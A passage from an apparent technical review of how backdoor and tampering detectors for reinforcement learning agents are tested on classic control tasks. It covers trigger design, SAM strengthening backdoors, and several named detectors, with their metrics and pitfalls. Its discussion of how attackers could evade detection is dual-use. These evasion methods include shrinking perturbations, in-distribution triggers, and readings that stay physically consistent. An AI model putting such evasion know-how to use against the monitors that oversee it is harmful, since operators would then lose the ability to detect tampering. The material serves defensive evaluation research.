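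Some of the CartPole backdoors target actions that a clean agent would take anyway. One trigger sets the pole angle to −0.42 radians, a lean to the left, and its target action is a push to the left. A good agent pushes left when the pole leans left, because that brings the cart back under it. The attack can therefore succeed on an agent with no backdoor. The study reports success rates for clean agents only in two multi-agent games, where they were zero. Without the same baseline on CartPole, nobody can tell whether a detector that raises no alarm has missed a backdoor or correctly found none.

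The robotic averages have a different problem because the attacks varied widely in how well they worked. When the backdoor was added during training, the four attacks' success rates ranged from 0.03 to 0.97 on the robots, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 on classic control. Missing a backdoor with a success rate of 0.03 matters little, so detection rates are informative only for backdoors that work.

The small tasks alone would not have shown the study's main finding, that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the only one of seven interventions to make backdoors more dangerous. SAM is a training technique that prefers weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. On finished agents, it raised the attack success rate from 0.18 to 0.33 on the robots but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.68 on classic control. That drop is small compared with the variation between cases, so a researcher with only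 the classic control results would have concluded that SAM does nothing or helps a little.

### Does sharpness reveal a backdoor?

Ma and colleagues also looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the network. The clearest was the *sharpness* of the loss landscape, which measures how strongly the training loss reacts to a small change in the weights. They estimated it as λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a network at a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance ε in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about

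½λε²

With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if λ is 2 and by 1 if λ is 200.

Under backdoor training, the range between the highest and lowest sharpness grew by 635 percent, while the range of weight sizes only doubled. Ma and colleagues explain that the network has to learn a strong reaction to a rare signal from very few examples, which produces abrupt local changes.

The paper proposes sharpness as a basis for detection but does not test it as a detector, and gives no alarm threshold, true positive rate or false positive rate. The 635 percent figure can't replace these, because a range depends only on the two most extreme values. It could grow sevenfold even if most backdoored agents looked exactly like clean ones.

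Ma and colleagues name two obstacles to using sharpness as a detector: other causes of unusual sharpness are poorly understood, and normal values differ enormously between tasks. Sharpness ran from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one backdoor task and from about −26,000 to 36,000 in another. SAM is a third obstacle, because it cut the sharpness that backdoors caused to about 2 percent. A sharpness detector would therefore be weakest when training uses SAM, which also strengthened backdoors on the robots.

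CartPole would be a good task for measuring the missing error rates. Agents learn it quickly, so an experimenter could train several hundred clean agents and several hundred backdoored ones, set the detector's threshold using half of the clean agents, and count the errors on the other clean agents and all the backdoored ones.

### Triggers that no episode can reach

Each trigger in the study sets one reading to a fixed value. Most of the values for the three tasks also appear in *UNIDOOR* (Ma and others, 2025). The table compares the 2026 values with those an untampered episode can contain. The velocity limits for CartPole and MountainCar are rough calculations from the simulators' equations.

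| Task | Reading | Trigger value | Possible in an untampered episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart position | −4.8 | No, the episode ends at ±2.4 |
| CartPole | Cart velocity | 100 | No, the speed stays below about 10 |
| CartPole | Pole angle | −0.42 rad | No, the episode ends at ±0.21 |
| CartPole | Pole angular velocity | −100 | No, the speed stays below about 4 |
| Acrobot | Each sine and cosine | −1 | Yes |
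| Acrobot | Two angular velocities | 12.57 and 28.27 | Only at the simulator's speed limits |
| MountainCar | Position | −0.07 | Yes, on the way to the flag |
| MountainCar | Velocity | 0.07 | No, the car reaches about 0.062 at most |

A range check would catch all four CartPole triggers with no false alarms, so catching them is no evidence that a more elaborate detector is good. The triggers do suit the study's own purpose of comparing training techniques, because they never appear by accident.

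The Acrobot values of −1 pass a range check but usually fail another simple test, which is that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1. If the upper link hangs at 30 degrees, its cosine is 0.866 and its sine is 0.5. A trigger that changes only the cosine, to −1, makes the squares add up to 1.25. *UNIDOOR* used +1 instead of −1 for the cosines, which is harder to notice at the start of an episode because the arm hangs almost straight down and both cosines are already close to 1. With the trigger, the squares for each angle then add up to at most 1.01.

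The MountainCar trigger position of −0.07 may be a mistake, since −0.07 is the lower limit of the car's *velocity* and most of the other triggers are at the edge of a range. It still makes a better test, because every successful car passes through this position and a range check can't detect the trigger. A detector that compares successive readings would catch it from most positions. If the car is at −0.5 and the next reading is −0.07, it appears to have moved 0.43 in one step, about six times its maximum speed.

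A much harder test would use a trigger that is a genuine state of the task. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) introduced such backdoors. No reading has to be false and every transition obeys the physics, so detectors that look for altered readings have no alteration to detect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas and colleagues, 2024) examined the activity of neurons in the agent's network instead. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, some neurons reacted very differently when the trigger was in view than when the goal was, while others hardly differed. This method requires access to the network.

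On MountainCar, a defender could search for such a trigger by brute force. A grid of 1,000 positions by 1,000 velocities takes a million queries to a tiny network, and a plot of the chosen actions might show a strange patch. The defender would still have to decide what counts as strange, because clean agents also differ from one another. An Atari agent typically receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which is far too many to search this way. An inspection method that succeeds on MountainCar may therefore do so because the state has only two variables.

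### Three detectors tested elsewhere

Three defences published in 2026 have reported detection rates for backdoors in Atari games, simulated robots and wireless networks, but none has results on CartPole, MountainCar or Acrobot.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probabilities that a running policy gives to its actions. At each step, the score is

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

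where pₖ is the probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. The detector combines the average score over a run with the share of steps that have unusual scores. It raises an alarm above the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5 percent of clean runs should cause a false alarm. The AUROC was above 0.90 on four Atari games. Yu and colleagues left attackers who deliberately keep this score low to future work.

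The score might not work on CartPole. Suppose a confident agent always gives one push a probability of 1 and the other 0, and pushes each way half the time. The mean and standard deviation of each push's probability are then both 0.5, so a push in either direction scores ½(1 + 1) = 1. The score doesn't depend on the state, so it can't show that the agent pushed the wrong way. A long run of identical pushes would be suspicious, but the score doesn't depend on the order of pushes either.

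The repair step has a similar limitation. After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces about half of the agent's actions with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. This raised the average score of a triggered Pong agent from 2.1 to 18.2, slightly above its score of 16.9 without the trigger. In CartPole, the correct push depends on how the pole is leaning. The random start makes that different in every episode, so the pole would probably fall if actions were chosen by step number.

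*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes that the suspect agent plays without triggers. It then treats high uncertainty about a new step as a sign of a backdoor. Its AUROC averaged 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four two-player games with simulated robots.

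PolicyGuard caught 75 percent of the backdoored steps in Pong and 80 percent in Breakout under a newer attack, with false alarms on about 10 percent of clean steps. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the trigger, because the Atari agents needed at least seven bad steps to fail. If errors are independent, the detector has a better than 99 percent chance of raising an alarm within those four steps, but also a 34 percent chance of raising one within any four clean steps. CartPole would test the detector's speed about as strictly, since a backdoored agent can drop the pole in nine steps.

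Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and chose less conspicuous actions. In two of the robot games, the agent either didn't learn the backdoor, or played worse in normal conditions and became more uncertain. This is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy for evading the detector.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger before deployment. In two-player games, a planning algorithm tries sequences of opponent moves and concentrates on those that hurt the agent's performance most. The table shows how often a search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

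| Test | Plan2Cleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Ant robots | 94.6% | 58.6% |
| Wireless network, hardest backdoors | 73.5% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. The percentages come from repeating the search with different random seeds, not from testing different backdoored agents, so they don't give the chance of exposing a new backdoored agent. The random baseline shows that the Ant backdoors were fairly easy to find.

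CartPole has no opponent, so a similar search would have to falsify readings, and it would then find "triggers" even in clean agents. If every reading shows the pole leaning left, a good agent keeps pushing left until the real pole falls to the right. The defender would need a way to tell a planted backdoor from this ordinary weakness, for example by limiting how many readings the search may change and comparing the result with agents known to be clean.

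### Tampered rewards and training data

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, describes an attacker who reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well. In CartPole every genuine reward is 1, so a stored reward of −1 or 0.5 reveals the attack. In Acrobot a reward of 0 is genuine only when the arm reaches its target height, which can be checked from the next state in the same transition.

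Without an exact check, the small share of poisoned data makes false alarms a serious problem. Ma and colleagues limited their attacks to at most 400 of 100,000 training transitions, or 0.4 percent. A detector that caught all 400 with a false positive rate of 1 percent would also flag 996 clean transitions, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be correct. Discarding everything it flagged would remove only 1.4 percent of the data, which may be acceptable if the aim is to clean the data rather than prove an attack.

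*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes De-Pois, a detector that trains a second model on clean samples and uses it to identify poisoned ones. De-Pois therefore needs data that the defender trusts. On CartPole, a trusted copy of the simulator can generate any amount of this data.

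## How much of the detection is made easy by the simulator itself?

A trusted copy of the simulator can supply clean data and predict each reading exactly from the previous reading and the agent's action, so any difference from the prediction points to tampering. This works because, by default, CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot are deterministic after the random start and have no sensor noise.

Dann's Acrobot code sets the noise on the agent's actions to zero, and CARL, a library that wraps Gymnasium's Acrobot so that users can vary its physics, has the same default. MTEnv, Facebook's adaptation of Dann's code, calculates the readings directly from the state, without sensor noise. Gymnasium's *Classic Control*, an overview of the tasks, mentions noise on the actions, so a reader who relied on it could wrongly think that detectors tested on Acrobot had coped with random motion.

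The only remaining imprecision is rounding. The simulators return 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits.

### Checks that need no learning

Some relations between clean readings are so simple that a detector can check them in a line of code.

| Task | Relation between clean readings | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | New position = old position + new velocity | When the car hits the left-hand wall |
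| CartPole | New position = old position + 0.02 × old velocity, and the same for the angle | None |
| Acrobot | cos² + sin² = 1 for each of the two angles | None |

In MountainCar, the two sides of this relation agree to within a rounding error of about a ten-millionth. An attacker who alters a single reading in the middle of an episode can't satisfy it, because the next true position doesn't follow from a false position, and a reading with only a false velocity doesn't follow from the one before. The largest position error that Majadas and colleagues used, 0.025, is about 250,000 times the rounding error.

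A check that ignored the exception at the wall would raise a false alarm at every collision.

A cruder check uses only the velocity. The velocity can't change by more than 0.0035 per step, so an error of 0.025 makes it appear to jump by at least 0.0215, even if the true change partly cancels the error.

The full equation for the velocity also detects the steady attack that adds 0.025 to every position, even though transitions after the first are off by only about 0.0002. A neural network could easily have a prediction error of that size, but the exact equation has only rounding error, which is more than ten thousand times smaller.

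CartPole updates position and angle using the old velocities, so checking those updates exposes a false velocity one step late. An error of 0.50 in the cart's velocity makes the next position look wrong by 0.01. To detect the false velocity immediately, a defender also has to compute the accelerations.

The Acrobot check works because version 1 outputs six numbers for a state that has only four. The Farama Foundation's sample reading gives the first angle a cosine of 0.997341 and a sine of 0.07287608, and their squares add up to 1 within a ten-millionth. If a link hangs at 30 degrees and an attacker raises its cosine by 0.025, the sum becomes 1.044. Independent noise on the two numbers almost never leaves the sum at 1, so this check catches even errors that Majadas and colleagues' detector would probably miss.

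This check does not cover the two angular velocities, and an attacker can pass it by substituting the sine and cosine of another angle. It is also impossible in Acrobot-v0, which reported the angles directly.

Every comparison of detectors on the three tasks should include these checks. Majadas and colleagues' detector caught 61 percent of uniform attacks on MountainCar, probably with many false alarms. The position check would catch every isolated false reading with no false alarms, provided the experimenter counts both transitions around a false reading as attacked.

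The checks are meant to show how easy the simulator makes detection. They are less suitable as a defence, since a defender rarely has the exact equations of a real machine. A learned dynamics model such as PEDM approximates the simulator's equations from examples, so without noise its residuals on clean data consist entirely of its own errors. A test on the default simulator therefore mostly measures how closely the network has fitted a few equations.

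### Sensor noise and the AUROC

Noise makes the problem more realistic, but it also gives the experimenter a great deal of control over the result. Suppose a detector's scores on clean steps follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attack raises each score by δ. Call a random attacked score A and a random clean score C. Both vary, so the difference A − C has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

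AUROC = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The formula assumes that an attack moves the score in a known direction, but many detectors use only the absolute value of a residual. If the formula gives an AUROC of p, these detectors have an AUROC of p² + (1 − p)², because |A| is greater than |C| exactly when A − C and A + C have the same sign, and these two quantities are independent.

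| Shift caused by the attack | AUROC, direction known | AUROC, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| σ | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2σ | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3σ | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In MountainCar, a small amount of position noise can make the same attack much harder for the same detector to catch. Suppose the experimenter adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every position reading and leaves the velocities exact. The position check compares two noisy positions, so its residual has a standard deviation of s√2 when there is no attack. If an attacker then makes one position reading 0.025 too high, the AUROC for the transition into that reading is Φ(0.025/(2s)). This is 0.99 for s = 0.005 (0.3 percent of the position range), 0.84 for s = 0.0125, and 0.60 for s = 0.05 (still under 3 percent of the range).

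A better detector can recover some of the loss by using the exact velocities to project all earlier positions forward and averaging the results. This removes nearly all the noise from its prediction, but the newest reading is still noisy. The AUROC rises from 0.84 to at most 0.92 with s = 0.0125, and from 0.60 to at most 0.64 with s = 0.05. Changing s between these two values therefore affects the AUROC more than switching detectors does.

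Summing the detector's score over time also helps the defender if the attack keeps raising the score and the noise is independent. Over 16 steps, a shift of 0.5σ per step adds up to 8σ, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is only 4σ. This gives an effective shift of 2σ and raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.92. CUSUM uses the same effect. Correlated noise weakens it, so the experimenter's choices of noise correlation and noise level both matter.

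The check is also affected by where the noise is added. If an experimenter adds noise to Acrobot's sines and cosines, the squares of each clean pair no longer add up to exactly 1, so the check needs a tolerance. If the noise is added to the angles before they are converted, every clean pair still passes exactly, and the check catches the same attacks as before. Turning on Acrobot's torque noise doesn't affect the check either, because that noise changes how the arm moves, not how the simulator reports it.

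An experimenter could take the noise level from a real sensor or report results at several levels, as Nasvytis and colleagues did. An AUROC at one arbitrary noise level is weak evidence of the detector's quality. The agent should also train with the same noise, because one trained on exact readings may fail on noisy ones even without an attack.

### The best any detector can do

Noise also sets a limit that no detector can beat. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* between clean and attacked trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of readings and actions. This distance is the largest amount by which the attack changes the probability of any event. It ranges from 0, when clean and attacked trajectories are statistically identical, to 1, when they have no trajectories in common.

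A detector raises an alarm on some set of trajectories. That set has a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR) when there is no attack, and equal to the true positive rate (TPR) when there is one. By definition, the difference between these probabilities can't be larger than the total variation distance D. The share of missed attacks is 1 − TPR, so

FPR + share missed ≥ 1 − D

In MountainCar, for example, the starting position is random, uniform between −0.6 and −0.4 according to the Farama Foundation. If an attacker adds 0.025 to it, the reported position is uniform between −0.575 and −0.375. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, and each extends 0.025 beyond the other. D is therefore 0.025/0.2, or 0.125, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.875. One of the best possible detectors raises an alarm whenever the first position is above −0.4. It has no false alarms and catches one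 attack in eight.

Suppose the attacker also adds 0.025 to the position in the second reading and leaves the velocity alone. The first velocity change depends on the true starting position, so it doesn't match the reported starting position. No clean episode could produce this pair of readings, so D rises from 0.125 to 1, and a detector with the exact equations makes no errors.

This jump happens only because the simulator has no noise. The mismatch in velocity is about 0.0002. If both positions and velocities carried noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, the second reading would add very little information, and the error rates would still have to sum to almost 0.875. Later readings would gradually add more. A longer record can never lower D, because a detector can ignore the additional readings.

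*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) states the limit with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also zero when the two situations are statistically identical. In that case no detector can do better than random guessing. A larger network or more training data can bring a detector closer to the limit but can't change the limit itself.

### When both sides have to learn

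The limits above assume that the defender knows what clean trajectories look like. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an agent that has learned Q-values but no model of the physics. The attacker first watches the system to learn a model of how it behaves, then takes control of the system and sends the agent readings from that model.

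Their detector checks whether each Q-value still agrees, on average, with the kind of target used to train a DQN. At each step, it calculates

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. It averages d separately for each combination of state and action and ignores combinations that have come up too rarely. If the Q-values are wrong by at most ε, no average should exceed (1 + γ)ε in the long run without an attack. The detector raises an alarm when the largest one does.

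Rani and Franceschetti prove that this guarantees detection without false alarms, given enough data, if

Φₘᵢₙ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Here Φₘᵢₙ, which is unrelated to the bell-curve function above, is the smallest effect, over all states and actions, that the attacker's model errors have on the expected reward plus discounted future value. The condition therefore requires the defender's value errors to be small compared with the effect of the attacker's model errors. The detector may still catch an attack when the condition fails, because the alarm depends on the largest average and the condition depends on the smallest effect.

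The left-hand side shrinks in proportion to the fraction of time the attacker is active. If the attacker is active 10 percent of the time, the agent's value errors must be ten times smaller. Those errors fall with the square root of the amount of training data, so the agent needs about 100 times as much data.

The learning time the agent needs also grows linearly with the attacker's learning time. Rani and Franceschetti tested this on a random walk with 11 positions, three actions and a discount factor of 0.4, running 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations where detection usually succeeded from those where it usually failed, as the theory predicts.

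Those results can't be taken as figures for CartPole. The required learning time is proportional to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for a discount factor γ of 0.4 but almost 4 million for 0.99, a common choice on the control tasks. The guarantee also requires each state-action pair to recur many times, but continuous readings almost never repeat. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states to future work.

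CartPole has a more basic obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, a perfect agent's value is 100 in every state from which it can save the pole. If the attacker reports one such state in place of another, d is 100 − 1 − 0.99 × 100, which is zero. The detector gets no signal from the swap, although the false reading may fail the simplest physics check. Rani and Franceschetti (2023) covered this case in an earlier version of the theory, *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where they noted that detection is infeasible when all states have the same value.

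The 2026 paper also presents linear growth as a lower bound for any detection algorithm, but the proof assumes the condition used for the paper's own detector. A defender who already has the simulator's equations needs no learning time to notice an attacker whose model is wrong. The bound is better read as a limit on detectors that rely on learned values.

Determinism makes it easier for an attacker to simulate the task. After n observations, the variance of an estimated transition probability p is p(1 − p)/n. In a deterministic task with a finite number of states, every p is 0 or 1, so one observation of each state and action gives the attacker a perfect model. MountainCar has continuous states, but its equations are published online. The lack of noise exposes a carelessly altered reading, but it would not protect against an attacker who could replace all the readings with a faithful simulation.

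Control engineers partly counter such attackers by adding a small secret signal to the commands and checking that the readings respond to it. This is hard to do in CartPole because it has only two actions, so the agent would occasionally have to make a push it would not otherwise choose.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can make the attack smaller so that it is harder to detect. In the noisy MountainCar example with s = 0.0125, the shift of 0.025 gives an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC falls to 0.69 when the shift is halved and to 0.60 when it is halved again. If an experiment tests only the original shift, its result of 0.84 applies only to attackers who choose that shift.

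A smaller shift will usually do less harm, so a detector's main value against an informed attacker is to limit the harm the attacker can do while staying hidden. A useful experiment would measure the largest loss of reward an attacker can cause while raising an alarm in at most, say, 5 percent of episodes. A detector could have a mediocre AUROC against tiny perturbations and still do well on this measure, because the attacks it missed would be harmless.

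The experimenter would have to search for the most damaging attack under that constraint, and might not find it. The result would still be more informative than a detection rate for attacks designed before the detector existed. In tests that included CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that attacks designed to avoid detection were significantly harder to detect automatically than existing attacks.

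Results for fixed attacks are optimistic because an attacker who can choose among several attacks that do enough harm can pick the one the detector catches least often. A TPR of 0.90 against a fixed attack is therefore an upper limit on the TPR against an attacker who has that option and others. Adding more fixed attacks to the test can lower this limit but never raise it. Tuning the detector on the same attacks can raise the measured TPR without improving the worst case.

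## How are detection results reported, and when do the numbers mislead?

Researchers who test detectors on these tasks use at least seven measures, and the same detector can look excellent on one measure and useless on another. In the table, *precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is another name for the true positive rate (TPR).

| Measure | What it answers | What it leaves out | Usual unit |
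|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on attacked steps | How many attacked steps raise an alarm? | False alarms | Step |
| AUROC | How often does an attacked step score higher than a clean one? | The threshold | Step |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | How precise are the alarms, averaged over all levels of recall? | The threshold, and how rare attacks are outside the test | Step |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | How good are both at one threshold? | Which of the two is the problem | Step |
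| False positive rate (FPR) at 95% TPR | How many clean steps raise an alarm if 95% of attacked ones do? | Whether a defender could find that threshold | Step |
| Detection delay | How long does the first alarm take? | False alarms before the attack | Episode |
| Reward kept under attack | Does the agent still do its job? | Whether anyone would notice the attack | Episode |

The most common measure is the AUROC. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that it provides no rule for when to raise an alarm, so they also report detection delay. Aljaafari and colleagues give only AUROCs in their results tables, without confidence intervals, but their abstract describes the improvement as about 5 percent in "accuracy". Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at one threshold. If an AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.90, the number of correct decisions at the chosen threshold may rise by more than 5 percent,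 by less, or not at all.

Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. If an attacker alters one step in 10,000, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99 percent accurate.

F1 and AUPRC depend on how much of the test data is attacked, so readers need to know that share to interpret either score. In OOD-RL-Bench, published by Mittag and colleagues in July 2026, the anomaly lasts for 334 of an episode's 500 steps. A detector that raised an alarm at every step would have a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.67 on the same episodes, 0.5 if half the steps were anomalous, and 0.0001 if one step in 10,000 were anomalous.

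Reward is the natural measure for defences that raise no alarm. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, for example, uses it to compare four ways of choosing actions with the same trained CartPole networks, using five seeds and 50 episodes. But reward is a poor measure of a detector whose alarm hands control to a human operator, because the operator's success then matters more than the agent's.

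### What an average delay hides

An average detection delay mixes late alarms with missed attacks. Nasvytis and colleagues record a missed attack as a delay equal to the full length of the episode. In 200-step episodes, an average of 100 could therefore mean that the detector always takes 100 steps, or that it catches half the attacks immediately and misses the rest.

OOD-RL-Bench records a missed attack as a delay equal to the number of steps left in the episode. This works when episodes have a fixed length, but a CartPole episode ends early if the pole falls. If a missed attack made the pole fall after nine steps, the miss would count as a delay of nine steps, which is a better score than a correct alarm after ten. Experimenters can avoid this problem by reporting the share of attacks missed separately from the median delay for the attacks detected.

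Detection delays should also be compared with chance. Mittag and colleagues tested fourteen detectors on six tasks, including Acrobot, in a November 2026 study. They set the detectors' thresholds so that about 5 percent of clean steps raised an alarm. With independent random alarms at that rate, the first alarm would come about 19 steps after a fault began, on average. Nine of the fourteen detectors were slower, with average delays from 27 to 225 steps.

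Those nine were not necessarily worse than random. Their alarms were probably concentrated in some episodes and absent from others, and an episode without an alarm adds hundreds of steps to the average. The experiment also included very weak faults. Still, a delay of 15 steps is only slightly better than the 19 expected by chance.

The delay also doesn't include false alarms raised before the fault. The Acrobot faults began about 167 steps into the episode, so a detector with a 5 percent FPR would have flagged about eight clean steps by then.

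### Why nearly all alarms can be false

An FPR as low as 1 percent per step still produces a false alarm about every two simulated seconds in CartPole, which runs at 50 steps per simulated second.

Suppose an attacker alters one step in 10,000 and the detector has a TPR of 95 percent. In a million steps, the 100 attacked ones cause 95 alarms and the 999,900 clean ones cause 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, if π is the share of steps that are attacked,

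precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Raising the TPR hardly helps, because even if the detector caught every attacked step, under 1 percent of its alarms would be real. The FPR has to fall to about one in 10,500 (one false alarm every three and a half minutes) before half the alarms are real, and to about one in 95,000 (one every half hour) before nine in ten are.

This problem doesn't appear in published experiments because their test data contain so many anomalies. In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests, about half of the steps are anomalous on average, so a detector with a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 1 percent would have a precision of 99 percent. Security researchers use the term "base-rate fallacy" for the mistake of expecting the same precision where attacks are rare.

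Counting episodes instead of steps changes the result, but false alarms can still far outnumber real ones. A million steps make 2,000 full CartPole episodes, or about five and a half hours. Suppose all 100 attacked steps fall in one episode, and the detector catches 95 percent of attacked episodes with false alarms in 1 percent of clean ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms for a single real one. That might be acceptable if checking an alarm takes a minute, but not if every alarm shuts down a production line.

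Two detectors with the same FPR per step can interrupt the operator at very different rates. If 10,000 clean steps in a million raise an alarm, they could be 10,000 separate alarms, or 20 500-step episodes in which the alarm stays on throughout. The number of separate alarms per hour is more useful to an operator, but papers on these tasks rarely report it.

Short episodes can also raise the false positive rate. Wu and colleagues warn that one detection method in their survey may produce many false positives in short tasks because it has too few actions to judge.

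### When the anomaly score only follows the clock

Suppose a detector's score rises steadily during every clean episode. The scores here are invented:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose an experimenter starts an attack at step 5 that has no effect. The detector's scores are the same as they would be without the attack, but every step labelled "attacked" scores higher than every step labelled "clean" because the scores were already higher from step 5 onward. The AUROC is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the detector has not detected the attack.

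Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench partly to expose this error. They trained one DQN agent to land the spacecraft in LunarLander and fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes. They tested the detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 episodes of each. Every anomaly began at step 166 of 500.

They deliberately repeat the example's mistake in their *null baseline*, which labels everything from step 166 onwards as anomalous in episodes that contain no anomaly. A detector whose scores don't depend on time should therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly two similar stretches of data drift apart, reached 0.81. Five other detectors, including PEDM, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.38, which means their anomaly scores tended to fall during an episode, so an ordinary test would underrate them.

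Their remedy is *matched-time negatives*. For each anomalous episode, the experimenter also runs a clean episode from the same random seed, then compares the detector's scores after the anomaly begins only with the clean episode's scores at the same steps. In the example above, both sets of scores are 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

Without the clean twins, Lyapunov divergence and PEDM would have looked almost equally good, with average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.94. With the twins included in the comparison, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.54, while PEDM fell only to 0.87.

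The benchmark also reports a simpler correction, which subtracts the null AUROC from the ordinary one and adds 0.5. This gives about 0.59 for Lyapunov divergence and 0.76 to 0.80 for PEDM, well below PEDM's matched-time result. The correction lowers good detectors' scores too much because AUROC can't exceed 1, so drift adds little to a score already near 1. Mittag and colleagues recommend it only as a diagnostic.

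Matching doesn't remove every effect of drift. If a real attack adds 0.5 to each score in the example, every attacked score is higher than its twin's at the same step. But the matched-time AUROC still compares each attacked score with all four clean ones, so it is only 0.63. A detector can avoid this loss by subtracting the usual clean score for each step before it raises any alarms. In Mittag and colleagues' November study, this improved their detector's AUROC by 0.009 and shortened its delay by 16 steps.

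Drift is likely on the classic control tasks too. A car in MountainCar starts at rest and reaches the flag at speed, so a detector whose score rises with speed would appear to detect any attack in the second half of an episode. Clean twins are easy to produce on these deterministic simulators, but a clean episode may end before the attacked one. If the clean car reaches the flag at step 110 and the attacked car is still in the valley at step 200, the last 90 attacked steps have no clean twin. The experimenter has to leave those steps out or compare them with something else, and should report which.

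### The best-ranked detector was the slowest

The table gives the average results of all eight detectors across the nine anomalies in OOD-RL-Bench. The AUROC and FPR use matched-time negatives.

| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | A next state far from 1,000 predictions | 0.87 | 0.38 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.84 | 0.38 | 49 |
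| Kernel density | A state that is rare in clean data | 0.73 | 0.61 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Prediction networks that disagree | 0.72 | 0.64 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | A state that a network reconstructs badly | 0.71 | 0.67 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | A state far from the clean average | 0.65 | 0.74 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of data that drift apart | 0.54 | 0.74 | 262 |
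| CUSUM | Deviations that add up over time | 0.50 | 0.81 | 146 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest detection delay. Both results are correct, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while delay also depends on the threshold. PEDM's threshold was its highest score on held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors used only a high percentile of their held-out clean scores.

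When the experimenters exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The strict threshold alone doesn't seem to explain such a long delay. If PEDM's scores were independent and normally distributed, and the threshold were the highest of 3,000 clean scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would raise an alarm after about 11 steps. A few clean scores were therefore probably far above the rest, perhaps from moments when the spacecraft's legs touched the ground. With this kind of threshold, one such outlier is enough to make a detector almost never raise an alarm.

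PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps in the November study, which used a looser threshold. The tasks and faults also differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the threshold rule caused much of the delay.

The results for each anomaly varied far more than the averages suggest. This table shows the detector with the highest AUROC on each one.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
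|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.00 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Readings delivered late | PEDM | 0.70 | 0.85 | 323 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Kernel density | 0.92 | 0.51 | 45 |
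| Exaggerated movements | PEDM | 0.93 | 0.17 | 297 |
| Exaggerated movements after one action only | PEDM | 0.64 | 0.88 | 334 |
| Gradually growing exaggeration | PEDM | 0.87 | 0.49 | 326 |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. With the stuck engine, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that catches 95 percent of the anomalous steps also flags half of the clean ones. In the row with a delay of 334 steps, PEDM raised no alarm after the anomaly began in any of the 20 episodes.

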